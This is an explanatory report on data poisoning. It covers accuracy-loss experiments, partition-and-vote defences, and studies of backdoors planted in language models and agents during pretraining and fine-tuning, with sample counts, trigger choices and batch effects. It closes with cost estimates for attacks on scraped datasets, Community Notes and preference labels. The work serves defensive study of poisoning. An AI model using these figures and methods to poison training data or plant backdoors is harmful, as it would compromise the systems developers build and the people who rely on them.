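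The attacker could add 5% to 20% as many samples as there were in the honest training data. Half of the added samples had one label and half had the other, and the attacker chose their feature values, between 0 and 1, to maximize the model's loss on the honest data.

| Dataset | Honest training examples (approximate) | Features | Accuracy lost with 5% poison, in points | Accuracy lost with 20% poison, in points |
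|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass fragments | 64 | 9 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Radar signals | 105 | 33 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Breast biopsies | 205 | 9 | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Colleges | 233 | 17 | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Orange juice purchases | 321 | 10 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Stock market direction | 375 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Banknotes | 412 | 4 | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Spam | 1,380 | 57 | 26.0 | 26.7 |

(The poison percentages are relative to the honest data. As shares of all the data, 5% is 4.8% and 20% is 16.7%.)

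More training data did not protect the spam filter, which had the largest dataset and lost the most accuracy at 5% poison. The biopsy model, trained on about a seventh as many examples, lost very little. The stock market model lost almost no accuracy because it was already close to chance, at 51.2% without poison.

These figures don't show that larger datasets are more vulnerable, because the datasets also differ in subject, difficulty and number of features. Costa and colleagues never varied the amount of data within one dataset. They also used the same penalty on large weights throughout. This penalty has less effect when there are more examples, so the spam model could fit its training data, including any poisoned examples, more closely. A direct test would train on, say, 300, 600 and 1,200 emails from the same collection, with the same share poisoned each time.

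Kearns and Li's limit means that no method can guarantee less than 5% error when 5% of the training data is poisoned, but the spam model's accuracy fell by 26 points. The limit applies to the best possible method, and the spam model used ordinary logistic regression, which is not designed to resist poisoned data.

Cutting the poison share from 20% to 5% would have improved the spam model's accuracy by less than one point, but the banknote model's by 15.5 points. Whether dilution is worth paying for depends on where a system starts on the curve of accuracy against poison share, which a test at a single share cannot show.

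The attacker could combine feature values in ways that no real email or banknote would, so the results overstate the threat to a system that checks its inputs. They may also understate the threat, because the attacks were only the best that a local search could find, and stronger ones may exist.

### Sixteen records in a study of 1,566 people

Standard errors in published research raise the same problem as those in the example of the average. In *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, Kim (July 2026) examined how far a few added records could move an estimate of cause and effect. One test used data on 1,566 people, some of whom had given up smoking, to estimate how quitting affected weight over ten years.

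People who quit differ from those who don't, so the analysis adjusts for 18 characteristics. It also gives extra weight to anyone whose choice was unlikely given those characteristics. Someone who quit despite a 5% chance of quitting represents about 20 similar people.

The attacker chose from a catalogue of plausible records. Each record combined a real participant's characteristics with a choice to quit or not and an unusually high or low weight change. The attacker could use each participant's profile only once. Kim then repeated the whole analysis with the chosen records included.

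The original estimate was a gain of 3.40 kg, with a standard error of 0.44 kg.

| Records added, relative to the original data | Largest fall found | Largest rise found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (16 records) | 1.34 kg | 1.48 kg |
| 2% | 2.02 kg | 2.22 kg |
| 5% | 3.36 kg | – |

Sixteen records therefore moved the estimate by 3.09 standard errors downwards or 3.39 upwards. Adding 5% removed almost the whole effect. Random additions moved the estimate far less. In Kim's simulated data, where the true effect was 0.5, adding 1% of randomly chosen plausible records moved the typical estimate by no more than 0.001.

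The bias formula shows how so few records could do this. To move an average by 1.34 kg, 16 records among 1,582 must lie about 132 kg from it, nearly eight standard deviations. Nobody in the study had to gain or lose that much, because the extra weighting multiplies an unusual result. R is therefore much larger than the range of the raw data suggests. At a 1% share, the bias would exceed the sampling error in any similar study with more than about 165 people.

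If the study had 156,600 participants and otherwise similar data, the standard error would be a tenth as large. Sixteen poisoned records would then move the estimate by about 0.3 standard errors, which hardly matters. Poisoning 1% of the records would still move it by 1.34 kg, or 31 standard errors.

The damage also fell more slowly than the poisoned share of the data. Cutting that share from 5% to 1% left 40% of the downward movement. In one set of simulations with 1,500 people, cutting it from 5% to 0.5% reduced the movement by only 31%. An attacker who can poison only a few records uses the most effective ones first, and refitting the analysis offsets part of a larger attack. The simple formula εR, which treats every poisoned sample as equally harmful, can therefore overstate the benefit of dilution.

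Limiting R helped somewhat. When Kim capped the extra weight at five, the estimate changed only from 3.40 to 3.42 kg, but 16 records could still move it by 1.12 to 1.21 kg.

### Judging a claim that a dataset is too large to poison

Anyone who claims that more training data protects overall accuracy should be able to say what limits the number of poisoned samples. If the limit is an attacker's budget B, and each submission costs c, then the attacker can submit k = B / c poisoned samples, and a larger dataset size n lowers their share. If no limit can be given, the safe assumption is that the number of poisoned samples grows with the dataset, in which case a large dataset is not evidence of safety.

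Given a value for k, two calculations can reject the claim without any experiment. If k / n is as large as the error rate that the system must guarantee, no training method can provide the guarantee. And if the system relies on averages, it needs

R × k / (n + k) < the largest acceptable shift

with R set by the most extreme input that the system accepts, including any extra weight that the system gives it.

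If R is 1, adding 1,000 fake reviews to ten million honest ones moves the average by at most 0.0001, which is too little to matter. Moving it by 0.01 would take about 101,000 fake reviews, which would cost $101,000 at $1 each or about $3,000 at 3 cents each. Whether fake reviews can matter therefore depends as much on the price of a submission as on the number of honest reviews.

Passing both calculations is not enough, as the spam model's 26-point loss shows. The operator should also measure accuracy on clean test data after an attack at the calculated share in which the attacker chooses both the inputs and the labels. Repeating the test at half and twice that share shows how much protection further dilution would add. The results apply only to overall accuracy, because an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor with a fixed number of samples, however large the dataset.

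## Does more training data prevent targeted errors and backdoors?

More honest data weakens an attack on overall accuracy because the attack has to outweigh all of it. Targeted attacks and backdoors only have to change the model's answers to chosen inputs or inputs that contain a trigger. In theory, a large dataset can protect against these attacks too, if the operator trains the model in an unusual way. In experiments with ordinary language-model training, extra clean data has mostly made little difference, and in some settings it has helped the attacker.

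### A limit that grows with the dataset

The best argument for dilution comes from Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Suppose the most data-efficient training method needs m honest samples to classify a particular input correctly. The conjecture is that with a training set of N samples, the largest number of poisoned samples that any method can tolerate on that input is about

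N / m

For example, suppose one film review in 1,000 contains a certain slang word, and nothing else in those reviews reveals the verdict. A method needs about 1,000 reviews to have one example of the word, so m is about 1,000. Among 10,000 reviews, about ten contain the word, so an attacker can create a tie, as in the earlier "sick" example, by adding ten more with the opposite label. Among a million reviews, the attacker needs to add about 1,000.

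If the conjecture is right, the number of poisoned samples a system could withstand grows in proportion to its data, even when the attacker targets a single input. But N / m applies to the best possible method, and an ordinary method may fail with far fewer poisoned samples.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi had proposed earlier, comes within a constant factor of this limit. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a group based only on the sample's content. The operator trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every new input. A poisoned sample enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

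Suppose 11 models vote on a review, nine for "positive" and two for "negative". If each poisoned sample can switch at most one vote, three could narrow the result to 6 to 5, which is still "positive", but a fourth could make it 5 to 6. Up to three poisoned samples, whatever they contain, therefore cannot have changed the answer. In general, this certified number is the largest whole number below half the gap between the top two vote counts.

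The certificate also covers backdoors. The operator does not need to know the trigger, because the models vote on each input as it arrives and the vote gap determines the certified number for that input.

More data allows more groups, which allow a larger gap. The table assumes that each model needs 200 reviews and that 90% of the models vote correctly.

| Reviews | Models | Vote | Poisoned samples tolerated |
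|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 45 to 5 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 450 to 50 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 to 500 | 1,999 |

An attacker who can buy 500 poisoned samples, as in the earlier base case, could overturn the vote in the first two rows but not in the third. The operator would need just over 250,000 reviews for this method to protect such an input from that attacker.

The protection varies by input. If the 50 models split 26 to 24 on a review, a single poisoned sample could produce a tie, so that review has no certified protection.

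It also depends on how much data each model needs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that dividing the size of the dataset by the number of samples the task requires gives a practical estimate of how many models an operator can use before accuracy suffers. If a film classifier needs 2,000 reviews to work well, 10,000 reviews are enough for five models, and even a unanimous vote tolerates only two poisoned samples. A company that needs most of the available text to train one good language model can hardly split it.

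The cost might be acceptable for a small model on a blockchain. Deploying fifty 1,000-word perceptrons would have cost about $160 at the November 2026 gas price. Each submission would still train only one perceptron, but a contract that used the vote to decide on refunds would have to run all fifty.

### The same 250 documents in 260 billion tokens

Most developers train one model on all of their data, so every poisoned sample affects the same model. Souly and colleagues tested how well clean data protects such a model during pretraining. This is the first and longest stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text.

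The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They poisoned each with 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

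Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They compared the perplexity of the model's output on 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250 or 500 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up very different shares of the data:

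| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training in all the models, after they had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

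In these four rows, the models grew along with the datasets, and a larger model may learn more from each document, which could have cancelled the effect of dilution. The runs with half and double the usual data are better evidence because they vary the amount of data but not the model size. They also gave similar results, but they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a single model, Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took partly trained copies and continued the training with some poisoned text. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. In one test, the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. In another, they started from copies that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text.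 A batch is the group of samples that the model processes before each update. All three copies learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches.

The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when many of them arrived in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model must go through a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. An attacker therefore probably needs fewer samples if they are scattered at random, as they would be in scraped text, than if they are clumped together.

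### Fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 samples

Companies fine-tune a pretrained model on a much smaller dataset to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues poisoned this stage, which let them vary the amount of data a hundredfold while keeping the model the same.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo the language-switching backdoor. The success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

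Dataset size had a slight effect. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5-turbo results in which the number of poisoned samples needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. On that curve, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%. Other formulas could fit the same points, as they acknowledge, so extending the curve to much larger datasets would be unwise.

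The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of data. Lowering the learning rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90. An operator could therefore gain more protection by lowering the learning rate than by collecting 100 times as much data, although the model would presumably learn less from each honest sample too.

### Clean training after the poison

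In most of these runs, the poisoned samples were spread throughout the training data, so the model kept training on new ones. The results change when clean data follows the poisoned data.

In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 updates. The backdoors faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In the Llama experiments, where they put all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean samples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

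Clean data also helped against the attack when it all came before the poisoned data. In that order, 20 poisoned samples were too few for the attack to work, though 100 were enough, and the attack needed more poisoned samples after 10,000 clean ones than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this result, which is one of the few in their work where more clean data made the attack clearly harder.

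A small amount of well-chosen data weakened the backdoor faster than a large amount of ordinary data. Researchers took GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German when the trigger appeared and fine-tuned them further on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these samples weakened the backdoor considerably, and with at least 100 its success rate fell below 30%. On Pythia, similar training reduced the rate almost to zero. The developers of a real model would not know which behaviour to train against, so the result mainly shows how fragile a backdoor can be and is less useful as a defence.

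### A more complex backdoor

Souly and colleagues also left open whether a more complicated behaviour would take more poisoned data. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested one such behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, including some poisoned documents, and then trained them in three stages on clean data to become agents that carry out a user's requests by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run the attacker's command.

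They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if the attacker's command appeared at least once. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the more effective of their two kinds of poisoned document gave these results:

| Parameters | Success with a trigger that could occur naturally | Success with a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
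| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models saw the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the larger ones learned more from the same poison. This supports the suspicion that, in Souly and colleagues' main runs, the increase in model size partly hid the effect of the increase in dataset size. The finding doesn't reassure developers, because they normally increase both together.

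The backdoor worked much less often when a smaller share of the data was poisoned. In single runs of the largest model with the rare trigger, the success rate fell from 20.0% with 0.1% of the data poisoned to 0.8% with 0.01% poisoned. It was 1.4% with 0.0005% poisoned (2,500 documents), an increase that Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

Ten times the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiment barely produced this backdoor. The two experiments differ in several ways, and the extra stages of clean training may explain as much of the gap as the complexity of the behaviour does. Hu and colleagues also used 100 billion tokens throughout, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the dataset fell together. Their results show that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor, but not whether this one would need more documents in a larger dataset.

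### When clean data made the backdoor stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) described cases in which clean data did harm, rather than just having little effect on a backdoor.

Earlier research had found that a model can pick up habits from another copy of itself through apparently meaningless data, such as lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and gave it ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story. It never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael.

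Next they mixed the same 5,000 lists with lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. With 100,000 of these clean lists, the new model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none with another name or no name.

The longer training that comes with more data does not explain this. A model trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many updates as the largest mixture required, still gave no German answers. Even training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced at most 4% German answers.

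Another test kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all or none were. A repeat gave a lower peak at a slightly different share, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact figures.

The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, with no second model involved. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label "7". After training on these and some correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the classifier labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 ordinary images of the digits 0 to 4 with correct labels, the figure rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, it fell to 6.2%.

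The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean images. In this case, the clean data extended an existing backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

### Why contrast can help the attacker

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has two inputs, one for the task (continuing lists of numbers) and one for the trigger (the name Michael). Every poisoned example contains both, so the training data does not show which one goes with speaking German. The task takes up most of each example and the name is a single word, so attributing German to the task requires a smaller change to the model, which training favours. When someone later asks for a short story, the prompt contains no list of numbers, so the model answers in English.

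Clean examples contain the task without the German influence. They rule out the task as the explanation, and only the name is left.

In symbols, with k poisoned and n clean examples, the share of the German habit that appears on prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + T / k + T / (A + q × n))

Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. T and A describe how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the trigger and to the task. (Clarke and colleagues write c and a for these two.) They chose T = 1,500 and A = 50 for illustration, which gives these values of L:

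| Clean examples | 5,000 poisoned, q = 1 | 5,000 poisoned, q = 0.1 | 500 poisoned, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 9% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 25% | 23% |
| 20,000 | 73% | 49% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 69% | 25% |

As n grows, the last term in the formula approaches zero and L approaches 1 / (1 + T / k). This upper limit is low when there are few poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. With 100 poisoned examples, the limit would be about 6%.

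The experiments also had a minimum, and it was sharper. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect on Qwen3-8B, 500 led to 18% German answers at the end of training, and 1,500 led to 70%. The effect also depended on how similar the clean data was to the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared.

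The formula fails in other respects. In it, adding clean data of the same kind never reduces the effect, but in practice it sometimes did. The runs in this table used 500 poisoned lists and batches of 128:

| Clean lists | Poisoned lists per batch, on average | Highest rate of German answers, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.51 | 10% and 24% |
| 50,000 | 1.27 | 16% and 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 0% and 6% |
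| 200,000 | 0.32 | 0% and 2% |

Dilution worked here once most batches contained at most one poisoned list, but it did not work with three times as many poisoned lists (1,500). The highest rate in each run then stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists, when batches contained an average of only about 0.5 poisoned lists. The formula also does not explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, the other language model in the study, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

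Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which dilution protected the model. In experiments by Rando and Tramèr, an attacker who poisoned less than about 5% of a chatbot's preference ratings failed to plant a backdoor that worked on all requests. In another study, hidden habits almost stopped passing from one model to another when a quarter of the data came from a model without them.

These experiments used small models and artificial poison, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. Still, their result undermines the common precaution of training a test model on one contributor's samples alone. An operator who does this may find nothing wrong, because the backdoor appears only after those samples are mixed with other data.

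### Some targets are harder to attack than others

An attacker can choose a backdoor's trigger, but a targeted attack involves an existing input, and the attack's difficulty depends partly on where that input lies among the honest data.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the difficulty of targeted attacks varies. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and tried to make a classifier mislabel each of 100 test images of planes as each of the nine other classes. They repeated each of these 900 attacks eight times. The attacker controlled 1% of the training images and could make only changes that people would not notice.

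The average success rate was 78.94%. In 58.67% of cases the attack worked all eight times, but in 17.44% it worked less than 40% of the time. An attacker targeting one of the difficult images therefore has a much lower chance of success than the average.

Without running any attacks, Xu and colleagues could predict which images would be hard to attack. They trained the classifier 100 times on clean data and recorded how often it classified each test image correctly during training. Later attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on the images it misclassified most often. On the images it classified most reliably, the success rate was as low as 47.28%, depending on which wrong label the attacker chose. This agrees with partition-and-vote training, where changing a prediction takes the most poisoned samples when nearly all the models agree.

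They also calculate a minimum poison share, which they call τ, for moving a model to a particular set of weights. It depends on how strongly the honest data would push the model away from those weights:

minimum share = push from the average honest example / a constant set by the number of classes

Because τ is a share of the dataset, the minimum number of samples the attacker needs grows with the dataset. If τ is 0.4%, the attacker needs at least 200 of 50,000 samples, or 2,000 of 500,000. This assumes that the extra honest data resembles the old and that the attacker still needs the same weights. If the honest data does not move the model away from those weights, τ is zero and the formula sets no minimum.

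Xu and colleagues leave backdoors out of their study because, they say, the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends mostly on the trigger. But the formula suggests why dilution might protect against targeted errors but not backdoors. Pictures of planes from honest contributors train a model not to call a typical plane a frog, but they don't train it to ignore a trigger that none of them contains.

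### Counting the honest examples that contradict the poison

The results are easier to reconcile if we count only the honest examples that contradict the attacker's. If a fraction r of the n honest examples contains whatever the attacker wants the model to misread, then r × n honest examples contradict the attacker's. The table applies this formula to the film-review classifier, with illustrative values of r.

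| What the attacker wants the model to misread | Share of honest reviews that contain it | Among 9,500 honest reviews | Among 950,000 honest reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "wonderful" | 1 in 20 | 475 | 47,500 |
| A slang word | 1 in 1,000 | About 10 | 950 |
| Reviews of one little-known film | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 | 95 |
| A nonsense word used as a trigger | None | 0 | 0 |

A hundredfold increase in honest data gives the attacker about 100 times as many examples to outweigh in the first three rows, but adds none in the last row. In that case, the attacker still needs enough samples for the model to learn the pattern, such as the 250 documents in the pretraining experiment or the 50 to 90 samples for GPT-3.5-turbo. That number depends much more on the model, the behaviour and the learning rate than on the amount of honest data.

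This account is an inference from the experiments, and none of these papers proves it. It fits the conjecture, since a pattern that occurs in one in 1,000 samples takes about 1,000 samples to learn, and N / m then equals r × N. It also fits Peinemann and colleagues' proof that a single sample can plant a backdoor in a linear model when the honest data leaves some direction among the features unused.

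Honest data can work against one part of what an attacker wants the model to learn while reinforcing another. The German questions with English answers weakened the language-switching backdoor, even though they contained no trigger, because they contradicted the behaviour itself. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the clean lists were evidence that the task alone did not cause the behaviour, so they strengthened its link with the trigger.

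The last row of the table also seems to conflict with the voting method, which can protect against a nonsense trigger. The difference is that a single model learns from all the poisoned samples, while each of 50 models learns only from those in its own group. If a model needs five samples to learn the trigger, and 45 of the 50 models would otherwise classify the review correctly, the attacker has to make 21 of those 45 misclassify it to win the vote. This takes 105 samples instead of five, and the number rises as more honest data allows more groups.

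### How far the language-model results extend

The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models now in use, and its backdoor produced only gibberish. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of how attackers might select their samples, includes a fine-tuning test on a much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5. That test used two poisoned examples and only 200 clean pairs, so it does not show what would happen if the two examples were among a million.

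A small public classifier can limit the triggers available to an attacker. For example, a nonsense word has no effect on a perceptron whose only features are 1,000 common words. The attacker has to build the trigger from those words, all of which also appear in honest reviews. More honest reviews should therefore make a backdoor harder to plant, though the rarest words on the list are likely to remain the weakest point. A language model that accepts arbitrary text does not restrict the attacker in this way.

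The operator can test this with the simulation runs described earlier, keeping the poison count constant while the honest data grows. Those runs should include several triggers, from a common word to one as rare as the model's inputs allow. The honest data should be the same kind that contributors will submit, since Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated data could hide the effect entirely. If the attack success rate for a trigger does not fall as the dataset grows, the operator has to rely on the price of submissions, or on splitting the data and taking a vote.

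## Working out what an attack costs

An operator who relies on the price of submissions to deter attackers needs to know the total cost of a successful attack and who could afford it. The equation k = B / c gives the number of poisoned samples that a known budget buys. Since operators rarely know an attacker's budget, it is more useful to start with the number of poisoned samples an attack needs and calculate what they would cost.

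### The calculation

1. Name the attacker's aim, such as lowering overall accuracy, changing the verdict on one film or planting a backdoor. Each aim needs its own calculation.
2. Estimate the poison count k that the aim requires. For overall accuracy, choose the poison share ε at which the damage becomes unacceptable, and set k = εn / (1 − ε). For a backdoor or a targeted error, find in simulation how many samples the model needs to learn it.
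3. Find the cost c of each poisoned submission and the fraction p of such submissions that gets past any filter.
4. Add the fixed costs F, which cover things like accounts and computing time.
5. Compare the total with the budgets of people who might want to do this.

In symbols, the total is

F + c × k / p

If an attacker can get data into training in several ways, the cheapest one determines what the attack costs. A $5 deposit on public submissions achieves little if the operator also copies reviews from a website where anyone can post for free.

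### An attacker with $10,000

With the film-review classifier at 85% accuracy, a 40-cent fee and a $5 deposit, each wrong label costs the attacker an expected $4.65. The table compares two sizes of honest dataset, assuming no filter and no fixed costs for the attacker.

| | 25,000 honest samples | 250,000 honest samples |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples that $10,000 buys | 2,150 | 2,150 |
| Their share of the training set | 7.9% | 0.85% |
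| Cost of reaching a 5% share | $6,120 | $61,200 |
| Cost of an aim that needs 250 samples | $1,160 | $1,160 |

If a 5% share is enough to ruin the model's accuracy, this attacker can afford it against the smaller dataset but not the larger one. The attack that needs 250 samples costs about an eighth of the budget for either dataset.

The figure of 250 samples is only an illustration, taken from Souly and colleagues' experiments on pretraining language models. Attacking a classifier that uses 1,000 common words might take far fewer samples or far more. If the true number is between 50 and 1,000, the attack costs about $230 to $4,650, so the conclusion for an attacker with $10,000 stays the same. Whether an attacker with $1,000 would succeed depends on the true number, which the operator would have to measure.

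The price of $4.65 also depends on accuracy staying at 85%. If the attack lowered it to 70%, later samples would cost $3.90 each, and $10,000 would buy between 2,150 and 2,560 samples.

### When the model refunds the attacker

The $4.65 figure may be much too high for a backdoor. The contract returns a deposit if the current model's prediction matches the submitted label. Suppose an attacker submits negative reviews that contain a trigger and labels them "positive". At first the model classifies most of these reviews as negative, and the attacker loses those deposits. Once the model has learned the backdoor, it classifies reviews with the trigger as positive, so the contract returns the deposits. This is an inference from the refund rule, and nobody appears to have tested it with a backdoor.

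If the backdoor works on 90% of triggered reviews, the model rejects only 10% of the attacker's labels, and each further sample costs

$0.40 + 0.10 × $5 = $0.90

An attacker could also submit all 250 samples during the waiting period before the first refund. If the backdoor works by the end of that period, even the earliest samples cost about 90 cents each. The attacker would have to tie up $1,250 in deposits but lose only about $225, including fees. Harris and Waggoner's proposal to raise the deposit when updates come quickly would increase both figures.

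A cautious operator would therefore assume that a backdoor costs an attacker only the submission fees. For 250 samples, that is $100 at the 40-cent fee, or $7 at the 2.8-cent fee of November 2026.

### Expired web domains

The best-known cost estimate for attacking scraped data comes from Carlini and colleagues, who calculated in 2023 that $60 would have bought an attacker control of 0.01% of LAION-400M. The same sum would have bought the same share of COYO-700M, a similar but larger dataset.

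To find domains for sale, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from each of two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains that speculators already held, because buying those is often slow and expensive. They ranked the rest by images per dollar. A budget of $1,000, which they call modest, would have bought domains hosting at least 0.02% of the images in every dataset and 0.79% in the most exposed one. Older datasets were cheaper to attack because more of their domains had expired.

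These prices are not proportional to the number of images. An attacker would buy the domains with the cheapest images first, so each further image costs more than the last. An attacker who wants only 250 images still has to buy at least one whole domain, with all its images.

Controlling an image is also less useful than controlling a full training example. The buyer can replace the image, but the caption stays as the dataset's index recorded it. Carlini and colleagues compare their shares of the data with the 0.01% that an earlier attack needed, but that attack assumed control of both image and caption.

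The $60 figure is no longer a reliable guide to current prices. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the integrity checks recommended by Carlini and colleagues, who also supplied patches for the most popular download tool. The dataset lists a cryptographic hash of each original image, and the tool compares it with the hash of the image it downloads. A replaced image fails the comparison, so p is close to zero for this kind of attack if the person downloading the data uses the check. Legitimate images also fail if the website has resized or re-encoded them.

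### Accounts cost more than votes

A more recent price is for an attack on Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each proposed note as helpful or unhelpful. X trains a small model on all the ratings and publishes a note only if people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Because the ratings are training data, a group that wants to publish a bad note can try to do so by submitting its own ratings.

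Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, estimated the cost of doing this for one note. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X, and the others were at Stanford. Their formula is

cost = preparation + votes × accounts per vote × cost of an account + votes × cost of a vote

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About $0 | The computing fits within free allowances |
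| Account | $3 a month | Cheapest prepaid phone plan, because X requires a verified number |
| Vote | $0.05 | Ten seconds at California's minimum wage |
| Votes needed | Typically 5 to 15 | Simulation on X's published data |
| Accounts per vote | 1 | Any eligible account can rate any note |

Ten votes therefore cost $30.50, of which $30 pays for the accounts. Five votes would cost $15.25 and fifteen $45.75.

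The estimate includes only one month of phone service, but accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate notes. Paying for all six months would bring the total to $180.50. The estimate also leaves out the 100 other notes that each account rated first in the simulation, which would add $5 per account at 5 cents a vote. With both additions, ten votes would cost about $230.

An attacker can spread that sum over many notes. If the same ten accounts manipulated 20 notes within the month, the cost per note would be about $12. But reusing accounts is risky because X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together and can discard their ratings.

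The number of ratings an attack needs depends heavily on the note. Fewer than ten extra ratings were enough for up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores. This fell to 7.0% when Selvam and colleagues limited the viewpoints to the range their simulated accounts had managed to imitate. Ten ratings were never enough for notes that the system already classed as unhelpful.

X's dataset contained 126.9 million ratings, yet fewer than ten could decide the outcome for some notes. This fits the explanation in the previous section, since an attacker has to outweigh only the honest ratings of the targeted note.

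The simulation covered the central part of X's algorithm but not its other safeguards. It also assumed nobody else would rate the note during the attack. In practice, publishing a note attracts additional honest ratings, which can take a bad note down again, so the real cost is probably higher than the formula's estimate.

Selvam and colleagues considered ways to raise each term. Stricter identity checks make accounts more expensive but exclude honest people, and requiring more votes delays good notes. They preferred to let only a random sample of users decide. If the sample contains 1% of users, an attacker needs about 1,000 accounts to get ten into it, which raises the cost from $30 to $3,000. X now uses a version of this. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings it requested, and withholds the note if the new score differs too much from the original.

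The operator of a film-review classifier could similarly choose contributors at random and send each a review to label. This would raise the attacker's costs without charging honest people more, but contributors could no longer submit misclassified reviews they had found themselves.

### Fewer flipped labels for the same effect

An attacker who cannot lower the price of a sample can try to use fewer. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, from November 2025, measured the possible savings for an attacker who can change only labels, in this case an annotator who chooses the better of two chatbot answers. An existing attack reverses 5% of these choices to make the chatbot's answers longer. The study looks for a smaller set of reversals with the same effect on the reward model.

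Such a set can exist because the last layer of the reward model has only one weight per feature. When there are many more samples than features, many combinations of flipped labels produce the same weights, and the attacker can choose the cheapest. In tests on artificial data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many samples as features.

The study repeated the test on three real datasets, using language models with between 3,072 and 5,120 features.

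| Labelled pairs | Pairs per feature | Reduction in flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| 160,800 | 31 to 52 | 20% to 30% |
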